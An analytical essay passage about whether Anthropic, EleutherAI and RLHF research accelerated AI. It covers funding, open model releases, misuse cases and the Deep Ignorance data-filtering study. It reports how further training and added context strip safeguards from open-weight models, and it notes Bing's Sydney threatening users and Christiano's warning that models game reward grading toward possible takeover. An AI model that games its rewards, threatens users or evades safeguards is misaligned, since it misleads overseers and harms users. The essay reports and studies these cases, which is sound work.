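A group of OpenAI staff left to start Anthropic at the beginning of 2021, with Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president. That May, Anthropic (2021) announced a first funding round of $124 million. Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Schmidt and Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. A year later, Anthropic raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then FTX's chief executive and a major donor to effective altruism. Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time.

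The forum list is accurate about these investors but omits the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grantmaker concerned with the long-run effects of new technology, which joined both rounds. It is the only such organization among the named backers. The others invested as individuals or through a business, so the charge applies more to the movement's donors than to its nonprofits.

Anthropic would probably have found the money for its first round elsewhere. Its founders had worked on GPT-3, then the best-known language model, and on scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size. But ordinary venture investors might have wanted a product sooner, whereas Anthropic said it would concentrate on research for the time being.

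Bankman-Fried's money was much harder to replace. According to the forum list, FTX invested $500 million, or 86% of the second round. Few investors in early 2022 would have risked that much on a company with 40 people and no product. Without FTX's money, Anthropic might have stayed small until ChatGPT's success that November made investors eager, or it might have relied on a large technology company for funding. Either way, it would have been delayed by perhaps a year. AI progress as a whole would have been delayed less, because some of Anthropic's researchers could have gone back to OpenAI or Google.

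Those two rounds came to $704 million. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so the early backers supplied 0.5% of the total. That share is too small to give them credit or blame for the whole company, but Anthropic could not have raised the other 99.5% if it had failed in its second year.

### Does a safety-minded lab help?

Anthropic's defenders say that someone will build powerful AI, so it should be people who take the danger seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the odds of disaster aren't fixed but depend on how developers train their models, how well they can see what goes on inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, so how companies build powerful AI matters enormously when many of them can.

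This is a good argument for careful companies, but it doesn't show that the world needed one more company. In 2021 there were few serious contenders, and Anthropic's founders added another. They were open about wanting capability as well as safety. Amodei said in 2021 that the aim was research that would allow "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems".

Anthropic has done real safety research. By its second funding round, it had worked out how parts of small language models function, trained models to be "helpful and harmless", and released a dataset so that other labs could do similar training. It argued that some safety problems appear only in large models, so researchers have to build large models to study them. It is less clear how much of this work would have happened without Anthropic. Its founders had already done research on interpretability and on learning from human preferences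 at OpenAI, and they might have continued there, with less say over how OpenAI used it.

Defenders also point out that all seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued their 1.69 billion shares at about $99 billion before the company went public. Anthropic (2026) completed its offering on 20 November at $83 a share. If the founders sold none in the offering, their shares would be worth about $140 billion at that price, and the pledged part about $112 billion, which is more than 3,700 times what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI.

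The filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, with recipients and timing undecided. Amodei has presented his pledge as an answer to concentrated wealth, and very little of it may go to AI safety. Counting it as an offset to the harm of speeding up AI is also somewhat circular, because the gift grows with the company. Someone who thinks Anthropic is making a catastrophe more likely won't accept a share of the profits as compensation.

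Anthropic's legal structure gives safety some formal protection. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, commits the company to balance shareholders' returns against the interests of the people it affects and the responsible development of AI. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the board, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks like a competent governance body rather than a safety body. It would also be unwise to rely on a board's formal powers after what happened at OpenAI in 2023.

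The charge that Anthropic speeds up the race has become much easier to make since that filing. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI, and the company told investors it would lose to rivals without this. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's founders feared a race, but its Claude Fable 5.2, released in November with a less restricted version called Mythos 5.2, ranked first in tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis.

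On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the speed at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that this conclusion rested on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

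Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, which hosted the 2015 conference, responded with a statement in which leading figures condemned Anthropic for a "reckless race" to self-improving AI. Defenders can answer that Anthropic at least set a threshold and announced when it had crossed it. Outsiders would know less about a company with no such policy, though disclosure doesn't slow development.

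On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that the company would not slow down on its own. The pause is the best evidence so far for the original case for Anthropic, since the company could not have held back a leading model if it had been behind or had never existed.

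The pause also covers only general release, so it doesn't by itself stop a company from training stronger models or using them in its own research, where the self-improvement would happen. If other labs also pause, the early investors will have helped create a company that could slow the whole industry. If the others keep releasing models, Anthropic will lose customers to them, and its new shareholders will want to know how long the pause will last.

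## EleutherAI's open language models

EleutherAI worked in public, so outsiders can check its record more easily than a donor's. The group trained language models similar to those that companies kept private, and released the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to the public. Its founders believed that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous and that more people needed to study it. Critics accuse them of speeding up the companies they worried about and of supplying models to people who misused them. Authors separately object to the text the group collected.

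### From GPT-2 to Pythia

EleutherAI's history begins with OpenAI's decision in February 2019 not to release the full version of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights). *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for publishing only a much smaller version. Connor Leahy, then a student, decided to reproduce the full model on computers that Google lent him for free through a programme for researchers. He put in about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800, and trained the model for about a week on hardware that he described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* as more powerful than OpenAI's. He then announced that he would release the result on 1 July and asked anyone who disagreed to try to change his mind.

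Staff at OpenAI talked to Leahy for an hour without changing his mind, but Buck Shlegeris of MIRI persuaded him. Leahy came to think that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers would need a habit of respecting each other's safety concerns. He had also learned that his copy of GPT-2 was poor. According to his *Addendum* to his posts, it scored 109.47 on a test of predicting words, compared with 8.63 for GPT-2 (lower is better). He still thought someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model, but he called his decision mostly symbolic.

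Two master's students with no experience in language modelling published their own copy of the model that August and described it in *OpenGPT-2*, so Leahy's decision not to release his delayed a public copy by two months at most. OpenAI released the original in November. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people rated the credibility of its text 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half the size that was already public.

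A year later Leahy was working on a more ambitious copy, this time of GPT-3, and he meant to release it. OpenAI had published a paper on the 175-billion-parameter model and let customers use it through a web service without giving them the weights. In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI as a server on the chat platform Discord for people who wanted an open version.

EleutherAI first needed text to train on, because OpenAI hadn't released its training data. On 1 January 2021 the group published a paper on the Pile, a collection of 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code and books. In a first-anniversary post, EleutherAI (2021) recalled that it had trained two GPT-Neo models as practice, forgotten about them for months, and been surprised by how much people cared when it released them. GPT-J took about five weeks to train and was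 roughly as accurate as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size, according to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J*. EleutherAI scheduled the release of GPT-NeoX-20B for 9 February 2022. A year later, *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presented 16 models with 154 saved snapshots of each, so that researchers could study how a model changes during training.

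| Model | Released | Parameters | A leading model at the time | Size compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (larger version) | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | 1.5% |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.4% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion | 3.8% |
| Pythia (largest version) | early 2023 | 12 billion | GPT-4, size undisclosed | unknown |

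None of these models came close to the frontier. But according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were each the largest public English-language model of their type on release. That count leaves out an earlier model that performed worse than much smaller ones. So EleutherAI did little to advance the best AI, but it considerably changed what people outside the big companies could do with AI.

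EleutherAI never built the open GPT-3 it had set out to build. By mid-2021 its code could handle a model of that size, but the chips needed to train one were in short supply worldwide.

### The case for releasing the models

Leahy withheld a weak model in 2019 to protect a norm, but two years later he was publishing better ones, modelled on a system whose weights OpenAI was keeping private. EleutherAI gave its reasons for publishing them in a 2021 blog post, "Why Release a Large Language Model?", and repeated much of the argument in the paper on GPT-NeoX-20B.

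One argument for open models is that some safety research requires looking inside a model, which researchers can't do if they can only send questions to a company's server. EleutherAI also argued that some abilities appear only in large models, and that the first AI to transform the world might be little more than a scaled-up version of existing models. If so, research on models similar to GPT-3 could apply to it.

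There is good evidence that EleutherAI's larger models were more useful than two public models from Meta for studying how models learn from examples. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) measured how much models improved when the prompt included five worked examples. GPT-J's average score rose by 5.3 percentage points and GPT-NeoX-20B's by 6.0, while the Meta models, with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, gained only 0.5 and 1.8 points.

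But EleutherAI could have given researchers access without giving it to everyone else. Meta later gave its largest OPT model only to researchers who applied. When a member of EleutherAI summarized the group's case in a comment on Hobbhahn and Räuker's post, the reply was that a model that helps safety researchers could equally help researchers who don't care about safety. Vetting applicants, however, would probably have shut out some of the students and hobbyists EleutherAI wanted to help, and Leahy had been one of them in 2019.

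EleutherAI's boldest claim was a number. It wrote that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 the moment it published the paper, because "the only secret was that it was possible". Suppose the paper brought AI forward by a year. On EleutherAI's view, everything else about GPT-3's release would then have added less than four days:

365 × 1/99 ≈ 3.7 days.

EleutherAI didn't show how it arrived at 99%, and its own history suggests that the figure is too high. The volunteers knew from their first day that GPT-3 was possible, and they had free hardware and a lot of enthusiasm, but after a year of work they had a model 3.4% of GPT-3's size. The claim is more plausible for companies with plenty of money. OpenAI estimated its lead over replications at about six months, and by mid-2021 several companies had announced models of a similar size or larger. Everyone else still lacked chips,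 data and engineering experience. EleutherAI supplied some of the data and engineering, so the fact that people already knew GPT-3 was possible doesn't make its contribution negligible.

A sympathetic forum user who had spent hours talking to Leahy and to one of GPT-J's developers tried to score EleutherAI's effects, using the harm done by the GPT-3 paper as his unit. He estimated the harm from the Pile alone at between 0.1 and 0.4 units. He thus implicitly rejected the 99% claim, since his estimate is at least ten times the harm that claim allows for everything after the paper.

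EleutherAI also argued that others would build such models whatever it did. It named six efforts that were already public, including Microsoft's Turing-NLG, Google's Switch Transformer and two large projects in China. It expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the damage, and thought trying to keep the technology from them was futile. Black and colleagues added that governments and companies rich enough to train these models are far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with them.

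This is convincing about governments and large companies. But most of the companies on the list kept their best models private, so EleutherAI was harder to replace as a publisher of models than as a builder of them. Meta published its models of 6.7 and 13 billion parameters in December 2021, six months after GPT-J. In May 2022, three months after GPT-NeoX-20B, it began releasing OPT, which included larger models. If Meta would have done the same without EleutherAI, then EleutherAI gave the public models of each size three to six months early. The true figure may be larger, because EleutherAI contributed to its own replacements, which might have come later or turned out worse without it. Meta trained OPT partly on the Pile, and EleutherAI's members contributed to BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that an international collaboration released that summer.

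Today's Chinese models make the replaceability argument look stronger. In 2023 Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told a US Senate forum that only the smallest of the world's five largest public language models came from the United States. The others came from the United Arab Emirates, France, China and Russia (Biderman, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*). Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, and they have their own money and their own reasons to publish. If EleutherAI had released nothing, people would almost certainly still be able to download powerful models today.

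The Chinese models are good evidence that EleutherAI's releases have little effect on what is available now, but weaker evidence that the releases had little effect in 2021. A company that publishes an excellent model in 2026 might not have published a mediocre one five years earlier, when few people wanted it. The Chinese projects also didn't develop in isolation from EleutherAI. WuDao, a large model from Beijing, used the Pile, and EleutherAI adopted a method from Chinese researchers for representing each word's position in a text.

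EleutherAI's remaining claim was that models of GPT-3's size could not cause a catastrophe, since GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over. It said it would not release a truly unprecedented model, such as one with a quadrillion parameters. So far it has been right about its own models. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B have been public for more than four years, and nobody has linked either to a catastrophe.

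The reasoning is less safe as a general rule. A developer that always stays slightly behind the frontier could use it to justify releasing increasingly powerful models, on the grounds that similar models already exist and have not caused a catastrophe. But a model that has done no damage behind a company's filters may do some once people can remove them. Black and colleagues saw part of this problem, writing that their argument depended on the circumstances of that release and that other developers should think carefully about their own. Their case for publishing a 20-billion-parameter model in 2022 is therefore a poor defence of publishing a near-frontier model in 2026.

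### Did the releases speed up other developers?

Black and colleagues predicted that the labs pushing hardest for new capabilities would gain little from GPT-NeoX-20B, because they already had better models. They were probably right about the weights. The best evidence that EleutherAI accelerated capabilities concerns its data and engineering, which it hardly discusses in its defence.

Biderman and colleagues list several large outside models that used the Pile. Besides OPT and WuDao, they include Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, which was one of the largest models of its day, and Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. AI21 didn't disclose Jurassic-1's training data in its paper. EleutherAI identified the data by getting the model to reproduce pieces of it, and AI21 then confirmed the finding privately.

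Google used a design from GPT-J in PaLM, its model with 540 billion parameters, which is a clear case of a frontier developer using something that a group concerned about safety had given away. A layer of a language model usually does two calculations in sequence, one that gathers information from other words and one that processes it. GPT-J's developers ran the two side by side, which made training about 15% faster in their code. At that rate, a 60-day training run would finish in about 52 days. Saving eight days on one run would advance AI as a whole by less than eight days, and Google's engineers might have thought of the same trick themselves.

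The time the Pile saved is harder to estimate. Volunteers needed months to assemble it, and a company with paid staff could have done it faster. Google and OpenAI had their own large datasets, and OpenAI, whose models led the field in those years, isn't among the users that Biderman and colleagues list. A reasonable guess is that the Pile saved its users weeks and advanced the frontier by a few days at most. Its effect on smaller developers was probably greater, since they couldn't afford to build a substitute.

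Critics also say that EleutherAI spread a norm of openness. It did try to: Phang and colleagues urged other researchers to work in the open and listed faster progress as one of the benefits. Anyone could read the group's discussions on Discord, and Phang and colleagues admitted that they couldn't check all of them for information that might do harm. But the leading companies became less open. Biderman complained to the senators in 2023 that the field was "heavily trending towards non-disclosure" of how companies train their models. If EleutherAI changed anyone's habits, they were probably those of academics and smaller companies.

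One email does show a frontier lab reacting to open models. On 1 October 2022 Altman wrote to OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to get funding. The email came out in *Musk v. Altman*, and the programmer Simon Willison posted the passage on his blog in July 2026.

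Altman named Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and didn't mention EleutherAI. But Stability supported EleutherAI's work and employed one of the researchers on Pythia. So by 2022 OpenAI was taking into account open releases of the kind EleutherAI had pioneered. It's unclear whether those releases made OpenAI any faster. OpenAI didn't publish the model Altman described, and its next open-weight language models, gpt-oss, didn't come out until August 2025. If his plan had worked, it might have slowed the field, because he hoped it would cut off funding to newcomers.

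A less direct argument links EleutherAI to ChatGPT. EleutherAI counts Stable Diffusion among the projects its members helped start or contributed to. Willison also quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI shelved its chatbot in the autumn of 2022 but changed its mind in November, after the products it preferred had failed to catch on inside the company and tools like Stable Diffusion had set off a boom. ChatGPT's success did start a commercial race, but nobody has shown that the boom influenced OpenAI's decision more than the failed products did, or that Stable Diffusion needed EleutherAI's volunteers. A critic would have to show both to blame EleutherAI for the race.

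### Misuse and copyright

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, revealed that he had trained GPT-J further on three and a half years of posts from one of the most toxic boards on the forum 4chan. Bots running the resulting model, GPT-4chan, wrote more than 30,000 posts on the forum in 48 hours. Kilcher then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, where people downloaded it more than a thousand times. Hugging Face blocked all access to the model after failing to find a workable way to restrict it to researchers. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who studies medical AI, said the experiment would never have passed an ethics board.

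EleutherAI certainly played a causal role here, since Kilcher started from GPT-J. The damage seems to have been small. The bots added abuse to a board that was already full of it, and Kilcher could have done something similar, if less convincing, with GPT-2 or one of Meta's models. The episode is more awkward for another part of EleutherAI's defence, that language models are a "Photoshop for text" and society should learn to cope with fakes instead of restricting the tool. Kilcher's bots wrote about ten posts a minute without him, whereas a person using Photoshop has to make each picture.

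In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had taken his own life after talking for six weeks with a chatbot on the app Chai. He had been very anxious about climate change, and his widow believed that he would still be alive without the chatbot. According to other press reports, the chatbot ran on a version of GPT-J that the app's developer had trained further.

The evidence that the chatbot contributed to his death is mainly his widow's account and the messages journalists saw. This is enough to take the possibility seriously, but nobody can know what he would have done without it. EleutherAI's role is less direct, since the app's developer chose the further training, designed the companion and decided which safeguards to include, and could have built the product on another model. But the open release removed one possible check. Companies that rented GPT-3 had to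 follow OpenAI's rules or risk losing access, whereas EleutherAI had no way to revoke access to GPT-J.

EleutherAI's role in the copyright dispute is easy to show, but how much harm it caused is harder to determine. Black and colleagues list the Pile's sources, which include YouTube subtitles and books from Bibliotik, a site for sharing pirated e-books. Authors have since sued companies that trained on those books. In the case against Meta, a federal judge ruled in 2025 that the training was fair use, but he stressed that the authors had presented little evidence of harm to their sales. The Pile made the copying easier, though companies could also find pirated books elsewhere, and some did.

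EleutherAI's openness helped its accusers because, as Biderman told the senators, people can search the group's training data for their own writing, which they can't do with a company's secret dataset. She said that openness had become a liability, and that every month she spoke to another organization that wanted to reveal more but feared the legal consequences. EleutherAI has since helped build the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text. The dispute has little bearing on the risk of catastrophe, so a person who counts only that risk can leave it out, though it may be the only charge that matters to a novelist whose books were in the Pile.

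### What researchers did with the models

EleutherAI says that its models have been downloaded more than 100 million times and that its research has produced over 200 papers. Downloads are a poor measure of research, because businesses and automated programs also download models, often repeatedly. Biderman estimated in 2023 that hundreds of researchers had used the group's three largest early releases.

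Some of that research would have been very difficult without EleutherAI. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J did better on sums that appeared more often in the Pile, which suggests that its answers were partly memorized rather than calculated. They had to count the sums in the training data, which outsiders couldn't do for GPT-2 or GPT-3 because OpenAI never published the text. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the GPT-Neo models to study how much training text a model can reproduce verbatim, which matters for both privacy and copyright. Black and colleagues also credit public models for work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who located and edited some of the facts stored in a model. GPT-2 was public by then, so part of that research could have gone ahead without EleutherAI.

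EleutherAI designed Pythia for such studies. Every model was trained on the same text in the same order, and researchers could examine snapshots saved during training. Biderman and colleagues used it to test whether a passage's position in training affects how likely a model is to memorize it. They found that position made no difference, so a developer can't protect private information by moving it to another point in the data. In another experiment, they retrained the last 7% or 21% of a run after making most of the pronouns in the data feminine, which reduced gender bias on the test they chose. They also found that the frequency of fact-related terms in the data affected accuracy only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, starting about 45% of the way through training.

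Even this project had a small capability spillover. The usual advice was to train small models on small batches of text. Biderman and colleagues used batches four to eight times larger without trouble, which let them spread the work over more chips and finish sooner. The finding helps people who train small models but probably does little for frontier labs.

EleutherAI also brought people into safety work. Leahy and Black left to found Conjecture, an alignment company, according to EleutherAI's 2023 retrospective. Another group left to start CarperAI, which worked on training models with human preferences, a technique whose commercial uses have also caused a dispute. The forum user who scored EleutherAI against the GPT-3 paper gave more weight to its influence on people than to its models. He valued the career changes of four of its five core members at between 0.25 and 1 unit of good, and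 the interest in alignment it created among other machine-learning researchers at between 0.2 and 1.

His total ranged from 1 unit of harm to 3.275 units of good, and he concluded that EleutherAI was plausibly net positive. He calculated the total by adding up the ends of his ranges, which he admitted is not how probabilities work. The larger problem is that he assumed a few people moving into alignment could make up for a large part of the harm done by the GPT-3 paper. Whether they could depends on what they went on to achieve.

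### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of open models

By 2023 other organizations were publishing large models, and EleutherAI said it could finally concentrate on studying them. One of its main subjects since then has been a weakness of every open-weight model: anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Developers usually train a model first and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, and a little further training can make it accessible again.

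In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to keep knowledge about biological threats out of language models by filtering the training data. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000 that are common in writing about biological threats. In one version of the method, they deleted all the flagged documents, which made up over 8% of the total. In another, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

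They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered text, and tested them on multiple-choice questions about biology that a weapon-maker might need to know. The unfiltered model got about half the questions right. The filtered models did little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and their general abilities declined little. To imitate an attacker, the researchers trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) from papers on the dangerous topics. The models improved but still did worse than the unfiltered one. The safeguards that other researchers had added after training typically failed within a few hundred steps of such an attack, whereas the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps.

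However, when the researchers put the relevant information in the prompt, the filtered models used it almost as well as the unfiltered one. An attacker who can find the right papers and give them to the model can therefore get around much of the protection from filtering. A second defence, which disrupts the model's processing when it starts on a dangerous topic, helped with this problem. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who combined further training with information in the prompt. The experiments used fairly small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, so the results may not carry over to a frontier model.

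The study still provides details that companies had not. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the study, points out that some developers say they filter their data for safety but, because of competition and copyright lawsuits, don't reveal how they do it, how much they remove or what difference it makes. EleutherAI published its code, data and models. Other researchers have begun to build on the study, and Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, a 2026 call for proposals from an American AI lab, cites it as earlier work on the problem. EleutherAI and FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, now also run a programme on making open-weight models safer during training. EleutherAI also studies deception and whether models can tell when someone is testing them.

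The study marks a change from the group's position in 2021, when it said that trying to keep the technology from bad actors was futile. It now hopes to stop those who lack data or expertise. But someone looking for help with a weapon can instead download a stronger, unfiltered model from China or elsewhere. If EleutherAI's early releases did little harm because others would have published similar models, its filtered models will do little good for the same reason, unless the companies that publish the strongest models start filtering their training data too.

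## Safety research that made AI products better

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training models on human preferences, is probably the most valuable thing safety researchers have given AI companies. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. Critics say it turned language models into something people would pay for and so helped start a commercial race. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early research, guesses that his work brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

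### From comparisons to ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. This works well when a programmer can write a formula for the reward, as with the score in a video game. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns one from people's choices.

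The model first produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Researchers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for methods of this kind, gives the usual formula. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

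exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73%. If the person prefers A, training adjusts the scores slightly. If the person prefers B, the adjustment is about 2.7 times as large because the prediction was further off.

In the last step, researchers train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model replaces the human judge and can grade far more answers than people could read. But it only estimates what people like, so the original model may learn to produce answers that score well without being good.

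Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that the method could be practical. The team, which included Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, then a nonprofit. They trained systems to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing them the true score. People judged less than 1% of what the systems did, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a complex new behaviour.

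The method took longer to work on language models. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he tried it on one in mid-2017, but the results didn't look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, another OpenAI researcher, started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first language model project the next year. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

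OpenAI then built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They still preferred InstructGPT's answers when it had only 1.3 billion parameters, less than 1% as many as GPT-3. Models of equal size had the same architecture, so the 85% reflects the training on human data. But that data included example answers to imitate as well as people's comparisons of answers, so the figure doesn't show how much the comparisons added.

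OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January, and its analysts could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

### A few days or a few months

Christiano published his defence early in 2023, while ChatGPT was spreading. He wrote that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits, because a model that only imitated good answers would do nearly as well. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought companies would by then develop it themselves. He expected safety researchers to account for a small part of AI progress overall, since there were few of them and they weren't trying to speed it up.

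Oliver Habryka replied that he was very confused by this, because RLHF seemed to him to be almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of this effect to RLHF.

Christiano and Habryka then estimated how much sooner the money would bring AGI. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion 2% to 5% of it. Christiano thought an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He believed the new money went more directly into AGI research than most AI investment does, and he saw a small chance that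 ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

The gap is wider for RLHF alone. Half of Habryka's estimate is four to eight weeks. Christiano gave no percentage, but if RLHF accounted for a tenth of ChatGPT's effect, his figures imply about one to three days. He later made a "wild" guess about his personal contribution, counting early language models as well as RLHF. He guessed that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and perhaps cut a few days from the time to powerful AI. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He thought this put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not in the top ten.

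Much depends, then, on how good ChatGPT would have been without RLHF. Two other OpenAI models from 2022 offer a rough comparison. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. A reader who had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation tried ChatGPT the day it came out and found it clearly better. OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF.

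Habryka found stronger evidence in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and began insulting and threatening users soon after its launch in February 2023. He believed Microsoft had trained it by imitation alone, and thought no company could make money from such a model. But he was relying on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen about the training. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained the model badly, since earlier models without RLHF hadn't repeated themselves the way Sydney did. Even so, Sydney showed a weakness in Christiano's comparisons, which measured typical answers. A company deciding whether to launch a chatbot also cares about its worst answers, and RLHF may have helped most with those.

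ChatGPT had other advantages over GPT-3. It was free, anyone could use it without programming, and its underlying model was better, so RLHF is unlikely to account for nearly all of the difference. But given the InstructGPT result, training on human data was probably more than a minor factor. A ChatGPT trained only by imitation would probably still have been popular, but OpenAI might have been more nervous about releasing it.

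Christiano also thought that OpenAI would have adopted RLHF without him. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, who specialized in reinforcement learning, would have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety too, and that among labs focused on capabilities, only Anthropic had its own version, built by many of the same people. DeepMind did train a chatbot called Sparrow on human feedback in 2022, but Irving was working there by then. The early expertise therefore seems to have come largely from one group. Without that group, companies might have had to wait a year or more for a polished version of the method, but AI as a whole would have lost much less time because companies could have used imitation in the meantime.

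Another reader objected to the defence, arguing that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and sped up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner or in a different way. His position is consistent if RLHF became useful to researchers before it became useful to companies. Language models in 2019 were too weak to sell to the public, however their developers trained them. Starting early gave safety researchers two or three years with the method, but brought commercial products forward by much less.

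He wanted that time for harder problems. People can't reliably judge work they don't understand, so he hoped to develop methods in which AI systems help them, for instance by debating each other in front of a human judge. Like RLHF, these methods learn from expensive human judgements, so RLHF had to work first. But he admitted that he had expected the first interesting results with a fairly small version of GPT-3, and had been wrong about the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on other things, which he considered the most compelling argument against the value of his work. He thought any serious harm came from safety-minded people helping to train language models at all.

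Wei Dai's warning about fixing the problems that company leaders can see also applies to RLHF. A raw language model ignores instructions and is sometimes abusive, so it is clearly not a finished product. RLHF removes most of that behaviour, whether or not it changes anything deeper. Christiano answered that companies would have used cruder methods to hide the same faults, and that researchers can still study models without RLHF. He said that keeping AI unhelpful to slow its progress is like lobbying against a better tax code so that people will resent taxes more.

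In November 2026 he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. Reward models have long had this weakness, and it now affects more capable systems. Christiano had said in 2023 that simple versions of RLHF would run into difficulties and might prove unworkable, so the warning doesn't contradict his defence. But it makes the bargain look worse, because companies got their product in 2022 and researchers still lack the deeper solutions that were supposed to follow.

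The warning also affects how much a few lost days matter. Christiano thought they mattered little because so little safety work was going on in 2018. That is right if safety work grows with AI's abilities, because everything after 2018, including the safety work, then happens a few days earlier. But some safety work, such as training students and passing laws, takes years however fast AI advances. For that work, the lost days come at the end, when many more people are working on the problem.

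### Interpretability and Goodfire

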